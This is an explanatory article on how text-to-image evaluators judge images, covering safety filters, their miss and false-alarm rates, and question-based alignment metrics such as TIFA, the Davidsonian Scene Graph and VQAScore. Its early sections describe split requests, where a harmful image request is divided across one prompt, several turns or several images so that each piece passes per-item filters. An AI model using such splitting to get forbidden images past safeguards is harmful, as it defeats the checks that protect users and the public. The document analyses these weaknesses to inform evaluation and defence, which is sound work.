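# Robustness of text-to-image safety and alignment evaluators to split prompts

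## What do text-to-image evaluators judge, and what is a split request?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Chat products now include these models, so a user can ask for a picture, look at the result and ask for changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone. Staff could not review that many images, so companies and researchers rely on evaluators, which are automatic systems that score an image, a prompt or a whole session of requests.

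Some text-to-image evaluators measure prompt alignment, which is how faithfully an image shows what its prompt asks for. Others estimate whether a prompt or image is harmful, and those that block or flag harmful content are called safety filters. Both kinds often work piece by piece. An alignment evaluator may check a long prompt one small statement at a time, and a safety filter usually judges a single prompt or image. This takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it can miss compositional harm, which exists only in the combination of elements that are each acceptable alone. It can also miss a split request, which is a harmful request that a user has divided so that every part looks innocent.

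### One prompt in a deployed system

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model that makes an image from the system the user deals with, and lists the checks that such a system may contain. When a user requests a picture, for example of a child playing a gambling machine, a prompt filter may examine the text and block it if it looks harmful. If the text passes, the generator makes the image, and it may have been trained to avoid some content. An image filter may then examine the picture, typically for content such as graphic violence or nudity. Some systems also check the prompt and the picture together. The user receives the image only if every check in place allows it.

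OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes one such system in use. Language models first check requests against OpenAI's policies and refuse requests that violate them. A separate multimodal model, trained to reason about the intent of a prompt, then checks all text and images entering the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. When a user uploads a photograph to edit, the system analyses the photograph and the instruction together. OpenAI does not specify how much of the earlier conversation these live checks cover. It describes reviewing whole conversations only for biological misuse, and it does so offline.

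OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts it designed to provoke forbidden images. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and in 1.09% of cases a forbidden image got past every check (1.41% for a sister model, Flare). For sexual content, the safeguards blocked most prompts (89.1%). The prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, and automatic labels decide which images count as forbidden, so these rates do not show how often users see forbidden images. The test sorts prompts by topic, such as hate or violence, and has no separate category for requests whose parts are each harmless on their own.

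Developers run other evaluators offline to compare models, not to check users' requests. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) describes the usual routine, in which each model generates an image for every prompt on a fixed list, each image is scored against its prompt, and the models are ranked by their average scores. In the paper's own run, with 1,000 prompts from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 91.18 out of 100 on one such score and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 76.26. These scores measure only how well images match their prompts, so a model could rank first and still produce harmful images.

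### Two meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" can be confusing because people who work on AI safety use it for something else, roughly whether a model behaves as its makers and the public would want. Zhang and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their "unsafe alignment rate" is the share of risky prompts for which the image contains everything the prompt asked for. Their "internal safety alignment" is training that makes a generator suppress harmful content. A model can have a very high unsafe alignment rate and almost no internal safety alignment.

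In the example of the child at the gambling machine, an alignment evaluator might check three atomic statements, the smallest claims in a prompt that it can check separately: there is a child, there is a gambling machine, and the child is playing the machine. A good generator satisfies all three and earns full marks. A safety evaluator with a rule against pictures of minors gambling should reject the same image, which breaks the rule more clearly the more closely it follows the prompt.

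Zhang and colleagues measured the gap with 5,851 prompts, each of which joins two harmless concepts into a combination that they judged harmful. One pair is "child" and "arcade", which they label underage gambling. The image model FLUX.1 showed both concepts in 99.35% of its pictures and avoided the harmful combination in only 1.57%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, avoided it in 58.71%, in large part because it often failed to draw both concepts. It drew both in only 47.97% of its pictures, and avoided the harm in just 13.93% of those.

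The exact percentages warrant some caution because they come from a classifier the team trained itself, and some of the labels are open to dispute (an arcade, for example, is not a casino). The finding that a weak generator can appear safe seems more reliable, since it depends mostly on whether both concepts are visible in the picture, which is easier to judge.

### From similarity scores to questions

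For some years the usual measure of prompt alignment was CLIPScore, introduced in 2021. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, and gives each image-prompt pair a single score for how closely their two lists point in the same direction. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP can treat a sentence as a bag of words, and so confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse".

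Winoground is a set of puzzles that each contain two pictures and two easily confused captions. A metric solves a puzzle only if it matches both pictures and both captions correctly. People solve 85.5% of the puzzles, random guessing solves 16.7%, and CLIPScore solved 7.8%. PickScore, a version of CLIP trained further on human ratings of generated images, did no better, solving 6.8%.

Researchers still use CLIP-based scores, but these can miss large differences between models. Zhang and colleagues reported one in 2026 alongside their own measures. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 did almost equally well on the CLIP-based score, with 0.2740 and 0.2734, although FLUX.1 drew both requested concepts in 99.35% of cases and Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 61.24%.

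Questions test order and relations more directly. A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question and returns an answer or the probability of one. An evaluator can ask one question about the whole prompt. Lin and colleagues, for example, ask whether a picture shows "the moon is over the cow" and use the probability of "yes" as the score. An evaluator can instead ask many small questions, so that a wrong answer also indicates which part of the prompt the image doesn't match.

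A vision-language judge is a general model that reads images and text and follows instructions. A developer can instruct it to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, or to decide whether a series of pictures is hateful. It differs from a VQA model more in how it is used than in how it is built, and the same general model can often fill either role. The important factors for split requests are how much material the evaluator receives at once and what it has to decide about that material.

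### Two kinds of decomposition

A decomposition-based metric computes its score from separate answers about each atomic statement in a prompt. Lin and colleagues describe an early one, TIFA, which turns the prompt "parent pointing at child" into questions about who is pointing and who is being pointed at, and returns the share of correct answers. In these metrics, the evaluator itself splits the complete prompt to check it more carefully.

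In a split request, the user divides a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. Some evaluators also divide requests into parts, but for an unrelated purpose. Such an evaluator can judge every part of a split request correctly and still miss the harm.

A user can split a request in three places. The simplest is within one prompt, where the same sentence mentions both the child and the gambling machine. A prompt filter then receives the whole request, so if it fails to detect the harm, the cause cannot be missing information.

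A user can also split the request over several turns, first asking for a child in a bright hall and then asking to add a gambling machine beside the figure. Neither instruction is objectionable alone, but the finished picture contains the combination, so an image filter might still catch it.

Splitting a request over several images removes that chance. One picture might show the child with a handful of coins, the next a row of gambling machines, and the last the child going home with a prize. No single picture shows a child gambling. A viewer has to see all three in order to follow the story, so an evaluator that receives them one at a time gets no image with gambling by a child to flag.

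The parts can include pictures as well as words. Zhang and colleagues also gave systems two harmless pictures to merge, or one harmless picture and an instruction to add a second element to it. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish their work from earlier research on multi-turn requests, which followed a single picture through a series of changes until it became harmful. They study groups of two to five pictures, each of them ordinary, that together tell a hateful story. Such stories have become easy to make because recent models keep characters and settings consistent from one picture to the next.

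In practice the forms overlap. Leng and colleagues produce their stories over several turns, one picture per turn, but the system described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can produce several images from one prompt. A session monitor, a safety evaluator that judges all the requests in a session up to the current one, covers requests split over several turns. It would also have to examine the images when part of the meaning is in one the user uploaded.

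### Misses and false alarms

A safety evaluator can fail by letting harm through or by blocking something harmless, and a single percentage usually hides one of the two. Leng and colleagues give a full set of rates for Q16, an older classifier for inappropriate images. They ran it on 969 picture stories that human annotators had labelled hateful and on 990 harmless stories with a similar look, and they stacked the panels of each story into one tall image so that the classifier received the whole story. Their rates correspond to these counts:

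| | Q16 flagged the story | Q16 let it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful story | 338 | 631 | 969 |
| Harmless story | 80 | 910 | 990 |
| Total | 418 | 1,541 | 1,959 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that an evaluator flags, here 338 of 969, or 34.9%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 80 of 990, or 8.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 338 of 418, or 80.9%.

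Precision needs the most care because it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the evaluator. About half of the stories in this test are hateful. If only one story in a hundred were hateful, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about 35 correct flags and 800 false alarms per 10,000 stories, a precision of roughly 4%. The filter test of Zhang and colleagues has about ten harmful images for every harmless one, and they warn that this inflates precision. One detector in that test, built for nudity and similar content, had a precision of 100% and a recall of 0.60%, meaning that it flagged no harmless images but missed almost all the harmful ones.

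Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, misleads in much the same way. LlavaGuard, another image-safety model that Leng and colleagues tested, flagged none of the stories but was still right 50.5% of the time, because about half of them were harmless.

Setting a filter to flag more readily usually raises both recall and the false-positive rate, because the filter catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. LlavaGuard raised no false alarms because it flagged nothing, while a filter that flagged every story would have a recall and a false-positive rate of 100%.

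Split requests make it especially hard to catch unsafe images without also refusing harmless requests. A filter could catch every picture of a child gambling by refusing all pictures of children, but nobody would want to use it. A recall figure for split requests therefore means little without the false-positive rate on harmless requests that contain the same elements. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI reports the share of unsafe images that got through but not the share of harmless requests that the system refused.

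## How is an image scored by asking questions about its prompt?

Decomposition-based metrics use a language model to break the prompt into atomic statements and turn each statement into a question. A VQA model then answers the questions from the image, and a formula combines the answers into a score. The questions depend only on the prompt, so a developer can generate them once and reuse them for every image made from that prompt.

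*What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) states the standard behind this scoring, which is that an image matches a text if it correctly shows every detail the text describes. The image may also show things the text doesn't mention. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and the picture includes a bonfire, no question covers the bonfire, so it doesn't change the score.

Researchers published four designs of this kind in 2023. A rival followed in 2024 that asks a single question about the whole prompt.

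### Counting correct answers

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest example to follow. It uses GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for most of the text work. The model receives 15 worked examples followed by a new prompt, then writes all the questions in one pass.

GPT-3 first lists the elements of the prompt, which are its nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and other short phrases. It sorts them into 12 categories, such as colour, counting and activity, so that a developer can see what kind of detail a generator gets wrong. It then writes two questions per element. For "three" in the prompt "A photo of three dogs", it writes the yes/no question "are there three dogs?" and the multiple-choice question "how many dogs are there?", with the options 1, 2, 3 and 4.

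Some of these questions are flawed, so Hu and colleagues filter them with UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that works only on text. UnifiedQA tries to answer each question from the prompt, both with and without the answer options. They keep a question only if the model picks the expected option and if its answer without the options shares enough words with the expected one. People who checked 1,000 of the remaining question-answer pairs found only 7 unreasonable.

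A VQA model then answers the surviving questions from the image, and the TIFA score is the share it answers correctly:

*TIFA score = number of correct answers ÷ number of questions*

An image with six correct answers out of eight therefore scores 0.75. Every question has the same weight, so an element with two surviving questions counts twice as much as one with a single question. Hu and colleagues also released a fixed benchmark of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 questions, about six per prompt.

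### Keeping the probabilities

TIFA records only whether the VQA model's answer is right, so a correct "yes" earns the image the same credit whether its probability was barely higher than that of "no" or close to 1. Two of the other designs from 2023 keep the probability of the answer.

VQ², the metric of Yarom and colleagues, generates questions from phrases in the prompt that could serve as answers. Grammar software picks out these phrases, such as "some grass" in "two girls are sitting on some grass". A language model writes a question to fit the phrase ("what are the girls sitting on?"), and another model tries to answer it from the prompt. If its answer differs too much from the original phrase, VQ² discards the question and its answer phrase.

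VQ² joins each question and its answer into a single yes/no question, such as whether "on some grass" is true for "what are the girls sitting on?" It doesn't put the open question to the VQA model because a correct answer may use other words, such as "a lawn". The yes/no wording is awkward, but it worked best of the formats tested. The VQA model, Google's PaLI-17B, gives the probability of "yes" for each question-answer pair, and the VQ² score is the mean of these probabilities.

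The Decompositional-Alignment-Score, which Singh and Zheng (2023) introduced in *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine*, uses plain assertions. A language model sees four or five examples written by people and then splits a prompt such as "a cat and a dog" into "there is a cat" and "there is a dog". It also records which words of the prompt each assertion came from. For each assertion, the VQA model produces one raw number for "yes" (α) and one for "no" (β). Singh and Zheng convert the pair into a score *u* between 0 and 1:

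*u = exp(α/τ) ÷ [exp(α/τ) + exp(β/τ)]*

Raising the constant τ, called the temperature, moves the assertion scores closer to 0.5. If α is 2 and β is 0, a temperature of 1 gives a score of 0.88 and a temperature of 2 gives 0.73. The final score is a weighted mean of the assertion scores, so a user can give important assertions more weight. Singh and Zheng mostly set all the weights to 1, which makes the final score an ordinary mean.

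They also used the separate scores to guide image repairs, which a single similarity score could not have done. Their system finds the assertion with the lowest score, gives the matching words of the prompt more influence and generates the image again, for up to five rounds. Human judges said that 43.66% of ordinary Stable Diffusion images accurately matched the prompt, compared with 74.16% after this procedure.

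### Statements that depend on each other

Separate questions can produce contradictory answers. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an image made from the prompt "A man in a wet suit is surfing". The VQA model answered "no" to "is there a man?" but "yes" to "is the man surfing?", so simply counting the "yes" answers would give the image credit for a surfing man even though the model found no man. Questions can also overlap. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" both test for the same motorcycle, so it counts twice.

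The Davidsonian Scene Graph, named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose theory of meaning inspired it, addresses both problems. A language model builds it in three steps:

1. It breaks the prompt into small units. An entity stands alone (motorcycle), an attribute comes with the entity it describes (motorcycle, blue), and a relation comes with the two entities it connects (next to, dog, bench). Features of the whole picture, such as bright lighting, also stand alone.
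2. It turns each unit into a yes/no question to which a faithful image would give the answer "yes".
3. It lists the parents of each question, which are the questions that need a "yes" before this one makes sense. "Is the motorcycle blue?" has the parent "is there a motorcycle?"

The questions form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from parent questions to their children and no path leads back to its starting point. If the answer to a parent is "no", all its children count as "no", whatever the VQA model would answer. The score is the share of questions that count as "yes".

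An appendix to the paper makes clear that the children stay in the calculation as failures, although the main text calls them "skipped", which could suggest that they are left out. The appendix also compares this rule with two alternatives. In a made-up example, the prompt is "a blue motorcycle beside a door" and the picture shows only a door. The VQA model correctly finds the door and no motorcycle, but it also answers "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle is blue and whether it is beside the door. The published rule gives 1 out of 4. Dropping the two children gives 1 out of 2, and ignoring the dependencies gives 3 out of 4.

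Cho and colleagues compared the three rules with people's answers to the same questions, using PaLI as the VQA model. Answers matched in 73.8% of cases under the published rule, 71.4% when they dropped the children and 65.2% when they ignored the dependencies. But the rule made almost no difference to how well whole-image scores correlated with human ratings (0.571, 0.561 and 0.570, respectively). The graph seems more useful for finding what is wrong with an image than for ranking images.

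In a small check on 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5% of the graph's questions were about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and that 97.5% were not duplicates, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore, introduced by Lin and colleagues, asks a model one question about the whole prompt: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability of "yes", so there is no need to split the prompt into statements and combine the answers. Yarom and colleagues used a similar method in 2023, but they first trained their models on 110,000 labelled image-text pairs. Lin and colleagues found that existing VQA models worked without further training. They then trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the wording of the question can affect how the model processes the image.

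Their main argument against decomposition is that it handles complicated sentences badly. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the Davidsonian method generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which is clumsy and doesn't specify which of the two people it is about. Such mistakes are much less likely with simple prompts, such as one describing a single red ball.

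The drawback of VQAScore is that it doesn't show why an image received its score. A score of 0.4 might mean that an object is missing, a colour is wrong or the VQA model misread the sentence.

| Method | Questions | What the score uses | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | Yes/no and multiple choice | Right or wrong answers | Share correct |
| VQ² | Yes/no, built from question-answer pairs | Probability of "yes" | Mean |
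| Decompositional-Alignment-Score | One yes/no question per assertion | Probability of "yes" against "no" | Weighted mean, usually with equal weights |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | Yes/no, arranged in a graph | "Yes" or "no" | Share of "yes", where children of a "no" count as "no" |
| VQAScore | One yes/no question | Probability of "yes" | Nothing to combine |

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually test such a metric by checking whether it ranks images as people do. Spearman's correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

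Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images, made from 160 prompts, on a scale of 1 to 5. TIFA's best version, which used the VQA model mPLUG-large, reached a correlation of 0.60 with these ratings, and CLIPScore reached 0.33. Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for the same prompts and the same five image generators. The correlation with the new ratings was 0.35 for TIFA, using a VQA model also called mPLUG-large, and 0.28 for CLIPScore. Cho and colleagues note that different people did the rating, so correlations from the two papers are not comparable.

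Their own test combined three ways of writing questions with three VQA models. VQ²A in the table is the question-writing method that VQ² builds on, but it doesn't rewrite the questions into yes/no form.

| VQA model | TIFA questions | VQ²A questions | Davidsonian questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-large | 0.352 | 0.212 | 0.463 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.460 | 0.426 | 0.442 |
| PaLI | 0.431 | 0.207 | 0.571 |

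The Davidsonian questions did best with two of the three models and slightly worse than TIFA's with the third, InstructBLIP. The choice of VQA model mattered about as much as the choice of questions.

Singh and Zheng tested their score on a larger set of 24,960 human ratings of images from 4,160 prompts. They report the results only in a chart, without exact numbers. For prompts with two to five subjects, their score followed the ratings more closely than CLIP-based and similar scores did. A method that compares the prompt with an automatic caption of the image did about as well as their score with two subjects, but did worse as the number of subjects grew.

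Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between splitting the prompt and keeping it whole, because they ran the methods with the same VQA model. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5. The first three columns show the percentage of cases in which a matching image-text pair scores higher than a mismatched one, so guessing gives 50. The TIFA column shows how often the metric orders two images as people do. The last column shows the share of Winoground puzzles solved.

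| Method | DrawBench | EditBench | COCO-T2I | TIFA prompts | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ² | 52.8 | 52.8 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 10.0 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 78.8 | 69.0 | 76.2 | 54.3 | 15.5 |
| VQAScore | 82.2 | 70.6 | 79.4 | 66.4 | 29.8 |

VQAScore scores highest on every set, but its lead over the Davidsonian method is small on the first three. Lin and colleagues say that the prompts in the rating benchmarks are simpler than Winoground's. On Winoground, VQAScore, which asks a single question, solves nearly twice as many puzzles as the Davidsonian method. The difference is larger still with their own CLIP-FlanT5 model. VQAScore solved 46.0% of the puzzles, while the Davidsonian method solved 9.8%, which is worse than guessing.

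These results do not prove that decomposition is the worse approach. VQ² does very poorly in the table, but with the much larger PaLI-17B it scored 82.6 on DrawBench and solved 30.5% of Winoground, so its weakness with LLaVA-1.5 is due in large part to the VQA model. Lin and colleagues also designed one of the methods they compared. The results are dated as well, since the rated images in the TIFA tests came from generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 and earlier models, and the VQA models date from 2023 and 2024. They show how the designs compared then, but are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge a current image.

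### How the combining rule changes the winner

All four decomposed designs average their answers in some way. Other rules are possible, and the choice of rule can change which image scores highest.

The prompt "a dog wearing a red hat sits on a bench" contains six atomic statements. Three are that there is a dog, a hat and a bench, and these have no parents. "The hat is red" depends on there being a hat. "The dog is wearing the hat" depends on the dog and the hat, and "the dog is sitting on the bench" depends on the dog and the bench.

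Suppose that a generator produces three pictures:

- In the scarf picture, a dog sits on a bench in sharp detail, but it wears a red scarf and there is no hat.
- In the fog picture, everything in the prompt is there, but fog makes all of it hard to see.
- In the orange-hat picture, everything is there and fairly clear, but the hat is somewhere between orange and red.

The table gives invented probabilities that a VQA model answers "yes" to each question. For the scarf picture, the model gives a low probability that there is a hat, but high probabilities that the hat is red and that the dog is wearing it. Cho and colleagues describe this kind of mistake.

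| Statement | Scarf | Fog | Orange hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| There is a hat | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| There is a bench | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The hat is red | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| The dog is wearing the hat | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The dog is sitting on the bench | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The plain mean of the scarf picture is 5.12 ÷ 6, or 0.853. We can apply dependencies to probabilities by setting a child question's probability to zero whenever the probability of one of its parent questions is below 0.5. The scarf picture then gets no credit for the hat's colour or for the hat being worn, and its score falls to 3.27 ÷ 6, or 0.545. The scores of the other two pictures don't change. The product multiplies all six probabilities, the geometric mean is the sixth root of that product, and the minimum is the lowest of the six.

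| Rule | Scarf | Fog | Orange hat | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.853 | 0.750 | 0.825 | Scarf |
| Mean with dependencies | 0.545 | 0.750 | 0.825 | Orange hat |
| Product | 0.249 | 0.176 | 0.288 | Orange hat |
| Geometric mean | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.813 | Orange hat |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Fog |

Each picture scores highest under at least one rule. The plain mean ranks the only picture without a hat first, because five confident answers outweigh one bad one, and two of those five are about the missing hat. Most people would probably call that the wrong choice. The choice between the other two is less clear and depends on whether a user minds a foggy scene more than a slightly wrong colour.

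The Davidsonian method uses yes/no answers instead of probabilities, which changes the scores again. With a cut-off at 0.5, the scarf picture gets 3 out of 6 once dependencies apply, and the fog and orange-hat pictures tie at 6 out of 6, so the scores no longer reflect the doubt about the colour of the hat.

The rules measure different things. If the probabilities are accurate, the plain mean is the share of the prompt that we should expect the image to satisfy. The chance that the image satisfies the whole prompt is at most the lowest of the probabilities, which for the scarf picture is 0.30, far below the mean of 0.853. The product equals this chance only if the statements are independent, and statements about a hat and its colour clearly are not.

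The product gives longer prompts lower scores even when the generator does equally well on every detail. If every statement has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.53 for six statements and 0.28 for twelve. The geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases, and for a single prompt it always ranks images in the same order as the product. The plain mean gives each statement less weight as the prompt gets longer, however important the statement is. A statement that fails completely lowers the score by 0.17 when there are six statements but only 0.05 when there are twenty. The minimum avoids this dilution, but one mistaken answer from the VQA model can determine the whole score.

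### Current practice

Soft-TIFA, the metric of the newer benchmark GenEval 2, still builds on decomposition, as does a model that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) present in *OmniVerifier-C1*. Earlier designs used separate language and VQA models, whereas OmniVerifier-C1 is a single vision-language model that writes the questions, answers them from the image and reports the share satisfied. Its instructions contain no rule for dependencies between questions, so it gives a separate verdict on the colour of a hat even when the hat is missing.

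Liu and colleagues built it to train image generators as well as to score them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a generator makes several images for a prompt and learns from the ones that score higher. A verifier that only accepts or rejects whole images helps little here, because an image with one flaw and an image with ten both get zero. Suppose a prompt has two statements and images are equally likely to satisfy none, one or both. Among pairs of images that satisfy different numbers of statements, an accept-or-reject score orders two-thirds correctly, because it cannot separate "none" from "one". Liu and colleagues prove that the graded score orders every pair correctly, but this is true almost by definition, because they treat the number of satisfied statements as an image's true quality and assume that the verifier counts them without error.

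The practical results are better evidence. On GenEval, an older benchmark that tests objects, colours, counts and positions, training with the graded score raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.66 to 0.77. Training with an accept-or-reject score raised it only to 0.68. FLUX.1-dev went from 0.68 to 0.79 with the graded score and to 0.70 with the accept-or-reject score.

The score depends on the verifier answering each question correctly. Liu and colleagues tested the verifier on 200 separate questions with human labels, and training raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 94.0%. Three of the paper's authors and two doctoral students each labelled a different 40 questions, so no label was checked by a second person. At 94% accuracy, if mistakes are independent, the verifier would answer every question correctly for only about 54% of prompts with ten questions.

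More questions do not always help. In another test with 200 samples, the average error of the overall score was 0.083 with up to 10 questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20 and 0.072 with 21 to 30. With too many questions, the verifier starts to generate repeated questions or questions about requirements that aren't in the prompt. If the prompt is for a red apple on a table, it might add a question about whether the apple is a fruit.

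The instructions are meant to prevent this by confining the questions to facts stated in the prompt. They require each question to have a yes/no answer that anyone could verify from the image, and they forbid questions about taste or emotion. The model does not always follow these rules. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt describes a train waiting at the platform, "ready to welcome passengers", and the verifier generates a question about whether the train's door is open, which the prompt never says. Another question is whether a scene combines city, music and magic "coherently", which is a matter of opinion.

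When the model does follow the instructions, every question is about what the user asked for. For the child at the gambling machine, none of the questions would be about whether the picture is acceptable. To check that, a developer would have to base the questions on a safety rule instead of the prompt.

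## How far can the question-answering scores be trusted?

A question-answering score can go wrong at every step. The language model may leave out part of the prompt, the VQA model may give a wrong answer, and the formula may turn mostly correct answers into a misleading total. Tests published since 2024 suggest that these scores can distinguish a good generator from a poor one, but that small score differences between good generators often mean little.

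### Statements that never become questions

If the language model writes no question about a detail, an image cannot lose marks for getting it wrong. For example, if no question for the prompt "a dog wearing a red hat sits on a bench" covers whether the dog is wearing the hat, a picture with the hat lying next to the dog gets full marks even if the VQA model answers every question correctly. A badly worded question can raise or lower the score, but a missing question can only raise the score of an image that gets the detail wrong.

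*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) identifies incomplete coverage as a problem for TIFA when prompts become more complex. Its own benchmark avoids this by building every prompt from a template, which also produces exactly one question for each part, or "atom", of the prompt. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms: two objects, two counts, two attributes and one relation. This only works for prompts built from templates, because when a user writes a prompt freely, a language model still has to find the statements in it.

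### Wrong answers add up

Small error rates compound, as the accuracy of OmniVerifier-C1 showed. If each answer is correct 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, a set of 10 answers is entirely correct about 60% of the time, and a set of 20 about 36%. To get all 10 right 95% of the time, the VQA model would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each question.

The effect on an average is milder, because one wrong answer in ten changes the score by only 0.1 and a wrong "yes" can offset a wrong "no". But errors still make close comparisons less reliable. If one image satisfies all ten statements and another satisfies nine, then at 95% accuracy the better image scores higher about 70% of the time, the two tie 23% of the time, and the worse image scores higher 7% of the time.

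Scores for real photographs give an idea of how large the errors were in practice. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) scored MSCOCO photographs against their captions using TIFA, the Davidsonian Scene Graph and VPEval, a metric in which a language model writes a short program that calls an object detector, a text reader and a VQA model. A reliable evaluator should give these photographs nearly full marks, because the captions were written to describe them. TIFA gave 83.0%, the Davidsonian Scene Graph 79.2% and VPEval 77.3%. One image generator scored slightly higher than the photographs on all three metrics, and Ross and colleagues suggest this is because real scenes are denser and so harder to process. Some captions are probably inaccurate, but most of the missing 17 to 23 points must come from flawed questions and wrong answers.

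Independent mistakes matter less when a developer compares two generators over a thousand prompts, because they largely cancel out, unlike mistakes that consistently raise or lower the scores.

### A bias towards "yes"

VQA models answer "yes" too often, and the questions in these metrics almost never penalise this bias. Ross and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to write questions for the three metrics and counted how often each answer was expected. The table gives the results for the MSCOCO captions.

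| | TIFA | VPEval | Davidsonian Scene Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, as a share of all questions | 56.8% | 61.5% | 100% |
| Yes/no questions with the expected answer "yes" | 99.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice questions whose first option is correct | 94.0% | 93.8% | none asked |

A program that always answered "yes" or chose the first option would therefore score about 97% on TIFA's questions and 100% on the Davidsonian ones without seeing any image. The real photographs scored lower on both. Ross and colleagues also calculated a random-guessing baseline (43.1% for TIFA), but they point out that it is not very informative when the correct answers are so predictable.

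If a VQA model with this bias answers "yes" to 98% of true statements and 30% of false ones, an image that satisfies half of its prompt gets an expected score of 0.64 instead of 0.50. Two generators that satisfy 90% and 80% of their prompts get 0.91 and 0.84, so the order is right but the gap is smaller. The order can change if one generator's mistakes are more plausible than the other's. A generator that draws a dark orange hat when the prompt asks for red may get more false "yes" answers than one that leaves the hat out.

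Ross and colleagues also tested whether the answers depend on the image. When they replaced each image with a random one, the scores dropped sharply, so the VQA models were not simply ignoring the images. Shuffling the words within the questions also lowered the scores. But when they replaced the VQA model with Flan-T5-XL, a language model that received only the question and the answer options, the scores were only slightly lower than the originals, probably because the expected answers are easy to guess from the wording. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an image matches its prompt, and a developer can learn more from a "no".

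For MSCOCO, the correlation between the number of questions and the score was between −0.92 and −0.97, and Ross and colleagues suggest that the VQA step might therefore be unnecessary. That conclusion is too strong. Longer prompts produce more questions and are also harder to draw, so some correlation is expected, and the number of questions can't be used to distinguish two images made from the same prompt. In every row of results, the correlations are also identical for all three metrics, which is odd because the metrics use different questions. Most of the correlations were much weaker for Winoground prompts.

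The most direct remedy is to add questions whose correct answer is "no". If the prompt asks for a red hat, the evaluator can also ask whether the hat is blue. A model that answers "yes" to everything then gets half the answers wrong. Ross and colleagues suggest either adding such questions or using a formula that corrects for the uneven mix of answers.

The bias remains when an evaluator asks a single question, as VQAScore does. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark TIIF-Bench in 2025, observed that putting the full prompt into the question can lead a model to agree with details that the image does not show. Some errors count against the image instead. Kamath and colleagues found that VQA models were stricter than people when judging actions such as one animal chasing another.

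### Misleading totals

Even when every answer is correct, a high average score across atoms does not mean that most images are fully correct. Kamath and colleagues asked people to check each atom in images made from GenEval 2 prompts, which contain between three and ten atoms. With the original prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of the atoms right, but only 31.0% of its images had every atom right. That is close to the roughly 36% expected if atoms failed independently.

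Correlation with human ratings, the usual evidence for these metrics, can also hide problems. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) argue that ratings mix up faithfulness with taste, and that tests with only a few images per prompt are too easy. Their test set, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts and about 2,800 images, with the images for each prompt arranged by number of errors. For "a boy in a green shirt poses with some fruit", for example, some images have no fruit, some have a blue shirt, and some have both errors. People may disagree about whether the missing fruit is worse than the wrong shirt, so the test never compares those two groups. It only requires that an image with both errors score below an image with one of them.

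Saxon and colleagues calculated an ordering score, the Spearman correlation between the scores and the number of errors, and a separation score, which measures how little the scores of neighbouring groups overlap. The "natural errors" columns cover only mistakes that generators made by themselves, not images that the researchers made or selected to contain a particular error. All figures are percentages, and the name in brackets is the VQA model.

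| Metric | Ordering, all | Ordering, natural errors | Separation, all | Separation, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| TIFA (InstructBLIP) | 76.5 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| TIFA (GPT-4V) | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph (InstructBLIP) | 79.0 | 62.0 | 84.2 | 71.9 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph (GPT-4V) | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 76.6 |

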